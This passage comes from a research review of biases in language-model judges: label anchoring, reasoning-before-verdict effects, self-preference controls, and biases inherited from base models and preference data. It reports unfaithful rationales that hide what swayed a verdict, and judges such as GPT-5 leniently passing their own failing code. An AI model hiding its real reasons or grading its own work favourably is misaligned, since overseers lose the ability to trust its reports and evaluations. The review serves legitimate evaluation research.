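They describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. Cue invariance also differs from faithfulness as defined above. A judge that follows an expert label and says so in its rationale is faithful, but it violates both equations. If a judge ignores all labels, it satisfies both equations even when the reasons it gives are made up.

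Tapwal and colleagues tested five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters on summaries of documents. In most experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges saw each pair in several conditions: without labels, with one summary labelled as a language model's and the other as an older extraction program's, with these labels reversed, with a credible but meaningless badge, and with the reversed labels followed by the original ones.

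The outcome anchoring score is the share of all movement in the verdicts that goes towards the side a label favours. Suppose a judge without labels picks the first summary in 40% of cases, the second in 40% and a tie in 20%. With a label that favours the first, the figures become 50%, 35% and 15%. Only the first summary has gained, so the score is 10/10 = 1. A change to 41%, 39% and 20% would also score 1, because the score measures the direction of the movement, not its size. Tapwal and colleagues report the size separately in some of their tests.

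With an ordinary prompt, all five judges scored 1.00 for the original labels and about 0 for the reversed ones. This would be strange if the judges were following the labels, because they could not tell which labels were true. The same pattern would also appear if the judges shifted towards the same summary whenever they saw any labels.

To measure rationale anchoring, Tapwal and colleagues turned each rationale into a vector and compared the vectors with and without labels, using only pairs whose verdict had stayed the same. Their distance is

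(1 − cos) / 2

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 for identical directions, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. They report distances of 0.75 to 0.81, about halfway between unrelated and opposite, which would make the rationales less alike than two unrelated texts. That is implausible for two short texts about the same summaries. The wording evidently changed although the verdict did not, but the figure is a poor guide to how much.

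They also tested a remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary and quotes the passages that support them. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The software locks the notes, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only these notes.
3. The scores add up to the verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

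The effect was largest in the condition that showed reversed labels first. After seeing the original labels, the judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts with an ordinary prompt, compared with 5 to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts moved towards that summary by 4 to 11 points with the ordinary prompt and by 0 to 2 points with Proof-Before-Preference.

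Part of this stability comes from the design, because the judge cannot revise its notes after seeing the second set of labels. The judge also sees labels while it writes the notes, so a label can still influence which passages it quotes. Tapwal and colleagues studied only summaries and give no confidence intervals. Still, the notes make the verdict easier to check, because a reader can see whether a quoted passage exists and supports the score, which is impossible with a remark such as "more fluent".

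### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge's verdicts usually improve when it reasons at length before deciding. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs that includes adversarial ones, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that asking for reasoning first was the best single strategy for Claude (87.0% accuracy), GPT-4o (76.4%) and Llama (70.5%).

The clearest comparison for bias comes from Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. Qwen 3 can run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before the answer, so they could compare the same model in both modes. They took 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known better answers, added cues and measured consistency, the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same. The results for the 4-billion-parameter version were:

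| Cue | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.36 | 91.27 |
| Claimed majority | 86.55 | 91.77 |
| Name of a model or human expert | 91.20 | 93.24 |
| Membership of a social group | 87.80 | 93.19 |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 89.19 | 93.76 |
| Padding of the worse answer | 73.86 | 83.48 |

Thinking raised average consistency for every cue, but not in every category. On the hardest chat questions, the name of a model or expert changed slightly more verdicts with thinking than without. The judge also ran at a temperature of 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it, and the consistency score does not subtract the verdict changes that would occur if the same prompt were run again. Some of the gain may therefore come from less noise rather than less bias.

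The gain probably also comes from greater ability, because a judge that can tell which answer is better is less influenced by cues. On the hardest chat questions, thinking raised accuracy from 60% to 79% when no cues were present.

Thinking makes a judge's verdicts steadier, but this does not show that it makes the judge's explanations more faithful. Padding still changed about 17 verdicts in 100 with thinking, and 26 without. Jayarao and colleagues did not measure whether the reasoning behind those 17 mentioned length. If the reasoning never mentioned length in either mode, the CAR would be zero in both, and thinking would not make a reader of the reasoning more likely to notice the bias.

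*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 are still biased as judges by claims that a majority favors an answer, appeals to authority, the order of the answers and distracting details. They were more robust than ordinary models on factual questions, but they tended to prefer whichever answer came later. They also had a bias of their own, in which phrases that imitate reflection in an answer, such as "wait, let me think", significantly influenced their verdicts.

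Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. Lukassen and colleagues tested 2026 language-model judges that write a short explanation before the verdict. The order of the answers hardly affects these judges' verdicts, but the median judge still changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Reasoning also has only a limited effect on self-preference.

Asking models to explain their reasoning before choosing made position bias worse in a related task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models choose between economic options with and without this instruction. With it, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen 3 8B, the bias reversed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. Judges may behave differently, because these models were making their own choices rather than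 grading answers.

Tapwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the judge to work through the four criteria, without locking any notes. When they padded one summary, verdicts moved towards it by 9 to 14 points, more than with the ordinary prompt. They attribute this to the criteria, which give the judge more ways to reward a superficial cue, such as counting padding as completeness. However, the template they print for this prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. If the judges followed it, they gave their verdicts before writing their reasons, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning before a verdict.

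### Whether short rationales are merely incomplete

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to this whole line of research. Any short explanation of a large computation must leave things out, so one that doesn't mention a cue may be incomplete rather than false. The objection applies well to the two studies by Marioriyad and colleagues, whose prompts asked only for a brief or concise justification.

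Zaman and Srivastava studied multiple-choice questions, not judging. They added a hint towards an answer that the model had not chosen on its own, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it, and looked at cases where the model switched to that answer. In at least 80% of these cases, the model's written reasoning did not mention the hint. They then sampled the reasoning 128 times per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. If c of n samples mention it, this chance is

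1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 with 16 samples, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in metadata, more samples made little difference for any of the three.

The 0.9 could arise even if each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, because the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would then be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Someone who read a single explanation would miss the hint 87% of the time. The model that checked for mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

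Their second argument is stronger. They took reasoning that the model had written when given a hint, but that did not mention the hint, and gave it back to the model with the same question and no hint. This reasoning alone made the hinted answer more likely, so the hint had influenced the reasoning, which had in turn influenced the answer. Similarly, an "expert" label might lead a judge to list more strengths of the expert's answer, and that list might then decide the verdict. The rationale would be a real cause of the verdict, but readers could not tell from it that the label had played a part.

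This cannot explain the zero in *The Silent Judge*. The prompt there asked for the choice before the reason, and a language model writes its output in order, so the written reason came too late to affect the choice. Short rationales can also mention a label, as equally short ones from Gemma 3 and Qwen3 often did. Whether a rationale that omits a cue is false or just incomplete matters little when looking for biases. The cues a judge mentions are worth testing, and researchers do use judges' explanations to search for new biases, but its verdicts may also depend on cues it never mentions.

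An experiment could show how much of judges' failure to mention the label comes from keeping their explanations short. Researchers would repeat the label swap on the same pairs, asking the judge to explain briefly, to explain at any length, or to list everything that affected its choice, including information about the authors. They would put the rationale before the verdict in half of the runs and after it in the rest. For reasoning models, they could also vary the thinking budget, as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) does for cognitive biases, with limits from 0 to 8,192 tokens and a count of the tokens each model actually used.

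Researchers would need to compare pairs whose verdict changed with the labels to pairs whose verdict did not. If rationales omit the labels because they are short, longer rationales should mention the labels more often, mainly in the pairs that changed. If mentions rise equally in both groups, the judge is only repeating what the prompt contains. Labels that did not affect the verdicts, such as gender in the 2026 study, would serve as a control. Researchers would also have to measure the verdict shift again under each instruction, because asking a judge to list its influences may change how much they influence it.

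## Self-preference and the dispute over its cause

Researchers cannot tell directly from a judge's verdicts or rationales why it erred, so they have to work out what effects each possible cause would have and test for them. They have done this most thoroughly for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output over equally good output from another model. Early studies mostly measured how often judges chose their own answers. Researchers now disagree about how many of those choices reflect bias and what causes the bias.

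### Four explanations and their predictions

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's and chooses its own in 60% of pairs. It may favour its own writing because it recognises it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which reported that the better a model recognises its own text, the more it favours it. If recognition is the cause, disguising the judge's text should weaken the preference, and a judge that mistakes another model's text for its own should favour that text too.

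The judge may instead favour familiar text, as Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). A model's own text is usually predictable to it, because it wrote the text by picking tokens to which it gave a high probability. The measure of predictability is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens and P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity falls to 2 if every token gets 1/2. If this explanation is right, a judge should favour text with low perplexity and have no preference between its own text and another model's when the two have the same perplexity.

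It is also possible that the judge's answers really are better. Reliable graders should then prefer them in about 60% of pairs as well.

Finally, the judge may be guessing. A model that could not solve a problem often cannot tell a right solution from a wrong one, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer. If it is guessing, it should choose another model's wrong answer to the same problem just as often.

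Self-preference would be a bias, as defined earlier, only if recognition or familiarity caused it. A judge makes no error when it prefers its own answers because they are better, and guessing is a capability error.

### Removing real differences in quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, address the possibility that a judge prefers its own answers because they are better. They collect "gold judgments" as a proxy for the answers' true quality, and subtract the judge's win rate under those judgments from the win rate it gives itself. If the judge chooses its own answers in 60% of pairs and they win 55% under the gold judgments, the bias is 5 percentage points.

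This method removes real quality differences as long as the gold judgments are right, but it cannot detect guessing. A formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, shows why. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better, r the probability that the judge chooses its own answer in those pairs, and w the probability that it chooses its own answer when that answer is worse. The judge's win rate for itself then exceeds the true win rate by

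(1 − a)·w − a·(1 − r)

A judge that guesses at random has w = r = 0.5. If its own answers are better in only 30% of pairs, the formula gives 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, or 20 points of apparent self-preference. If its own answers are better in 70% of pairs, the result is −20 points. Guessing therefore makes a weak model look biased towards itself and a strong model look biased against itself.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid the problem by using only pairs of answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted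 how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted the rate at which the same judge chose a designated answer in equal pairs written entirely by other models, so a judge that guesses should score about zero.

Eight models favoured their own answers by a statistically significant margin, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear effect. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with 42%. The nine negative results are hard to reconcile with the familiarity explanation, under which nearly every judge should favour its own text.

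The subtraction only partly removes a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does remove them. A model that favors long answers and also writes them will choose its own more often than the baseline, even if it would choose the same answers had another model written them. The scores from GPT-5 and Gemini may also be wrong. Yang and colleagues deliberately picked close cases and asked three experts to group answers of equal quality. The experts' groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

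### The evaluator-quality baseline

Roytburg and colleagues designed a test specifically for guessing, which they call the evaluator-quality baseline. It uses only questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than the answer of a reference model. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 17. The reference model answered 17, the judge answered 15, and a third model answered 13. The test has three steps:

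1. The judge compares its own answer, 15, with the reference answer, 17, in both orders. The researchers record the average probability that it votes for its own.
2. The judge compares the third model's answer, 13, with the same reference answer. If several other models also got the question wrong, the researchers average over them.
3. The researchers subtract the second probability from the first.

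If the judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time over many such questions and the other models' wrong answers 36% of the time, 4 percentage points are self-preference. The other 36 are errors the judge would make even without its own text in the prompt.

In symbols, the difference for question x is

Δ(x) = s(x, own, reference) − s(x, other, reference)

where s is the probability of a vote for the answer named first. A paired t-test divides the mean of Δ by its standard error, √(Var(Δ)/N), to check whether the excess could be due to chance.

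Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this baseline. One used tasks with checkable answers (competition mathematics, Python programming and the multiple-choice test MMLU). Chen and colleagues' study covered open-ended requests, truthfulness and translation. Panickssery and colleagues' study used news summaries, and the fourth covered reading comprehension. In 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge still chose its own wrong answer significantly more often than other models' wrong answers.

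The paper's best-known result is that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. The paper divides each judge's excess by the rate at which it originally chose its own wrong answers, so going from 40 points to 4, as in the example above, is a fall of 90%. The 89.6% figure doesn't mean that a typical judge has lost that share of a proven bias. The average fall was 98.8% in mathematics, 82.6% in translation and 67.6% in truthfulness. Averaging over the 50 combinations outside news summaries gives about 89.6%, which is presumably the source of the number. This average includes falls of more than 100%, where a judge chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own, and these partly offset the smaller falls of judges with a large excess.

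The table shows how much the judges differ. "Own" is how often a judge chose its own wrong answer, in per cent, and "excess" is what remained after the subtraction, in percentage points.

| Judge | MMLU: own | MMLU: excess | Mathematics: own | Mathematics: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9 | 2.8 | 48.1 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8 | 10.3 | 49.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0 | 12.9 | 35.7 | −2.8 |
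| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 19.3 | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7 | −12.6 | 30.6 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5 | 0.3 | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8 | 7.3 | 28.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 23.3 | 21.4 | −3.8 |

On MMLU, the excess grows with the size of the judge in both families. Guessing therefore explains nearly all of the self-preference in small judges but leaves a considerable part unexplained in large ones. But the large judges make few mistakes, so their results are based on small samples. Qwen2.5 72B's 20 points in mathematics, for example, are based on only 20 wrong answers.

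The matching is also imperfect because two wrong answers may not be equally wrong. A strong model's mistake may look more convincing than a weak model's, in which case a strong judge would favour its own mistake on merit. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only the two other models closest to the judge in accuracy. Averaged over mathematics, programming and MMLU, the excess was 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B, 3.9 for Qwen2.5 32B and 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. They regard the results as consistent with their main analysis, but only the Qwen2.5 72B result is more than two standard errors above zero.

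A judge may also make the same mistake when it grades as when it answers, and so favor the same wrong option whoever chose it. This would still be a capability error, though not guessing. To test this explanation, Roytburg and colleagues kept only wrong answers from other models that matched the judge's wrong answer. The excess was still 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B, so a repeated mistake cannot be the whole explanation for these judges.

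Poor matching can also hide a preference, as the news summaries show. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. But the models standing in for GPT-4 were newer, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when they lost to the reference summary.

Asking for reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the excess. It fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, but rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5 14B in mathematics. The runs with reasoning covered many more wrong answers, so the difference in samples may explain part of these changes.

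### Judges that pass their own failing programs

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested more recent judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, and each model then judged whether each program passed a given test. Because the researchers could run the programs, they knew the correct verdict. Their measure is a ratio:

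ratio = (share of its own failed tests that the judge marks as passed) / (the same share for unrelated models, on average)

GPT-5 marked 128 of its own 337 failed tests as passed, or 38%, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. That gives a ratio of 20, where 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same developer, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and slightly below 1 for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 235B.

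Pombal and colleagues confirmed that a strong model's bugs are harder to spot, as in the evaluator-quality baseline. They therefore compared programs that the twelve judges had graded with similar accuracy. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 among hard-to-grade programs, but it fell to zero among the easier ones, where GPT-5 caught all of its own failures.

Another comparison used only tests that both GPT-5's program and one competitor's program had failed, which comes close to the evaluator-quality baseline. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own program 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 7.1 times as often as gpt-oss-120b's. These ratios are uncertain because each is based on fewer than 250 tests, but both 95% intervals lie entirely above 3. Ordinary guessing is unlikely to produce such a gap. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5 could still be misreading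 a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it grades that program.

The effect was much smaller in other tasks. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. On HealthBench, which uses medical conversations, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, and it raised its own score by about 4.6 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.7. HealthBench has no checkable answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the correct verdict, which makes these numbers less certain than those for code.

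To test the familiarity explanation, Pombal and colleagues sorted all outputs by the perplexity that the judge assigned to them and compared own and unrelated outputs within each quarter. They could do this only for the nine judges with public weights. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, the combined ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for the medical conversations and 0.94 for IFEval. If familiarity were the only cause, the ratio would be 1 in every case, so the result for code is evidence against that explanation. But the quarter covers a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own text probably still has lower perplexity than the rest of the text in it. The other three quarters contained too little of the judges' own text for a useful comparison.

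They also asked each judge whether it had written each output. For the judge's own programs, the ratio was 1.88 when it recognised them as its own and 0.72 when it did not. The difference was smaller for the medical conversations (1.01 and 0.78), and for IFEval (1.16 and 1.09) it could be due to chance.

The recognition explanation predicts this, but a judge may also be more likely to claim a program because it thinks the program is good. It would help to know whether judges are equally lenient with other models' programs that they wrongly claim as their own, but Pombal and colleagues split only the judge's own outputs.

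### Telling a judge that it wrote the answer

Chae and colleagues changed the claimed author directly. Earlier experiments had done this with the names of real models. In one, the label "Claude" raised every judge's scores, so Claude's apparent self-preference may have come from its reputation. Chae and colleagues instead used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model".

The researchers also ran an experiment that removed the judges' writing style. Ten models, most of them from 2026, were each given 200 ready-made sentences about characters, events, settings and styles, and chose 20 that would make a good story. Each model did this 30 times. The models wrote no text, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence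 and two other criteria.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that adjusts for how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are. The average self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges and fell to zero when they excluded two judges that gave almost every selection the same scores.

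When Chae and colleagues let the effect vary between judges, they found no significant average effect but large differences between judges. This is compatible with the mixture of positive and negative biases that Yang and colleagues found, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average.

In the second experiment, each judge scored 40 of its own selections and 40 from other models, and scored every selection under each label. Each of its own selections was paired with one from another model that the judge had scored similarly without labels. The label "your own selection" raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with "another language model". The selection's actual source had no detectable effect, but this was expected because matching on the judge's earlier scores removes any self-preference already present in them.

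Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores under "your own selection" and lowered them under "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under "another language model".

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The label "your own" raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility. A simple preference for work labeled as the judge's own would not predict the lower feasibility score.

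Perplexity can't explain any of these shifts, since the selection or proposal was identical under both labels. An authorship label is therefore enough to change a score. But most judges in ordinary use see no such label, and the experiment does not show that they infer authorship on their own. Without labels there was no average effect, which fits the view that the judges did not recognise their selections, but Chae and colleagues did not ask them whether they did.

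Chae and colleagues also take the first experiment as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This argument is weaker. All the selections came from the same 200 sentences in random order, so they may have differed little in perplexity, and nobody measured the difference.

### What remains after the controls

Most of what early studies counted as self-preference arose because the judges' own answers were better or because the judges could not grade hard questions. The clearest remaining evidence comes from large models judging their own failures on checkable tasks: Qwen2.5 32B and 72B and Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, and GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b on code. Several judges also favour their own answers to everyday requests, LongCat-Flash-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.2 most strongly, but this result relies on other models' scores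 to measure quality.

Self-preference also depends on the task, so a single figure for each judge would mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavoured its own answers on Yang and colleagues' everyday requests, showed no clear preference on HealthBench, and was too lenient with its own failing code.

For the remainder, the evidence slightly favours recognition over familiarity. Experiments with authorship labels show that a judge's belief about who wrote a text can change its scores, and judges were more lenient with code that they identified as their own. None of these studies has shown a judge recognising unlabelled text and changing its verdict as a result. The available tests give familiarity less support, but they used broad bands of perplexity and could not include GPT-5, the judge with the largest effect. Steering experiments, which intervene in a judge's activations, could provide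 more direct evidence.

Strict self-recognition also does not easily explain one of Pombal and colleagues' results. The judge gpt-oss-120b wrongly passed its own failed tests 6 times as often as those of unrelated models, but it passed GPT-5's 9 times as often. GPT-5's bugs are harder to spot, which may account for part of this. Beyond that, the judge seems to respond to something the two models share, which they could have acquired from similar training data or from one model learning from the other's output.

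## How training gives judges their biases

A bias can enter at any stage of a judge's training, and later stages can weaken or strengthen it. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large amount of text, then usually instruction-tune it on example conversations. To turn it into a reward model, they train it on preference data. To turn it into a judge that writes text, they train it on verdicts and explanations, which often come from a stronger model, called the teacher.

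A judge may prefer a feature that is common in the answers labellers chose without having learned that preference from the labels, because the base model may already have had it. Such overlaps are fairly easy to find, but retraining the judge with only one training stage changed gives better evidence of where the preference came from.

### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied how much of a base model's preferences remain in a reward model built on it. Their method, exhaustive token search, starts with a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers append each token in the vocabulary as the answer, have the reward model score it, and sort the tokens by score. Because it tries every token, the search is certain to find the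 highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. In earlier work, two reward models trained by the same developer on the same preference data favored different answers. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used word lists from psychology for agency (individual goals, such as "success") and communion (relationships, such as "friends"). They had six Llama-based and four Gemma-based reward models score these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. This pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The difference is relative, because Llama-based models also scored communion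 words highly. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They compared the log probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 of the nouns as answers. Llama again ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

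They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward model in its own right. Training a model π₁ on a reward r, with a penalty for drifting too far from π₁, ideally produces a model π₂ whose probabilities are proportional to π₁ · exp(r), if r is suitably scaled. Up to a constant, the reward is therefore

r = log π₂ − log π₁

This formula gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, but it overrates tokens that both models almost never produce. Suppose a junk token has probability 10⁻¹² in Gemma and 10⁻⁸ in Llama, while a sensible word has probability 0.1 in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama. The log ratio is 9.2 for the junk token and only 1.8 for the word. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the junk token's score to almost zero and the word's to 0.63. With this correction, "Freedom" had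 the highest score of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 with a Llama 3 model.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models trained for the study. These started from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and were trained with the same settings on the same roughly 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. With a different dataset, the gap shrank as data was added, and it took about 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it. But at that size, a reward model based on Qwen, which favours communion even more than Gemma does, still differed clearly from the Llama-based one.

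Because the data and settings were identical, the choice of base model must have caused the gap. It is less clear which feature of the base models is responsible, because Gemma and Llama differ in pretraining text, architecture and size, and Christian and colleagues did not vary these separately. Their comparison of log probabilities shows only that the difference already exists after pretraining.

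How much this matters for ordinary judging is also uncertain. There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing is, so a preference for "Freedom" is not an error. A Llama-based judge would be biased if it scored an essay about freedom above an equally good essay about love, but the experiments used very short answers and did not test this.

### Counterfactual pairs and the labels in preference data

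A judge can learn to favor a feature if the chosen answers in its preference data contain that feature more often than the rejected ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they made 100 counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ mainly in that feature. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Each pair consists of the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

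Bharadwaj and colleagues define two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 34 of 100 pairs and a reward model prefers it in 60, so the skew is 34% for people and 60% for the model. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the model and people disagree, is then at least 26%. It can be as high as 94% if the model prefers the longer answer only in pairs where people do not. Even a model with the same skew as people can disagree with them often.

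The four reward models tested had all been trained on Skywork data. They preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it at roughly the same rate, and miscalibration for structure was only about 15%. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, and miscalibration exceeded 50% for both vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features. Three commercial judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic answer in about 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

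Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 Skywork pairs to see whether the training data could explain these preferences. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

A small imbalance like this can produce a much larger skew because of how reward models learn. The usual training method assumes that

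P(A preferred over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If lists win 65.5% of the time and the answers are otherwise equally good, the best fit gives a list a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. The reward model then prefers the list in every pair where nothing else differs, because even a small bonus decides a tie. A tendency of 65.5% in the labels can therefore become a skew close to 100%. The same calculation predicts that jargon should usually win too, yet its skew was below 50%. Adding jargon probably also makes an answer less clear, or the base model may have disliked it.

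On the counterfactual pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models exaggerate patterns in their training data. That is plausible for lists, but for vagueness, length and sycophancy, the correlation with the training labels was about the same as the correlation with people's choices on the counterfactual pairs. These labels therefore do not obviously explain why the models choose vague answers so much more often than people do.

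### Adding and deleting biased examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases by fine-tuning the finished reward models, using counterfactual data augmentation. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, so that the new pair would train the model to prefer answers without the feature. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, and for the structure and jargon features they also included some ordinary examples.

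Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. The results differ greatly between features. The table lists the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
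| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Only jargon and vagueness clearly improved on both measures. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, possibly by chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the models had not favoured those features more than people did.

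This experiment shows that new data can reduce a bias, but not that the original data caused it. Training on 1,000 new examples could teach a judge to penalize vague answers even if its earlier preference for them came from pretraining.

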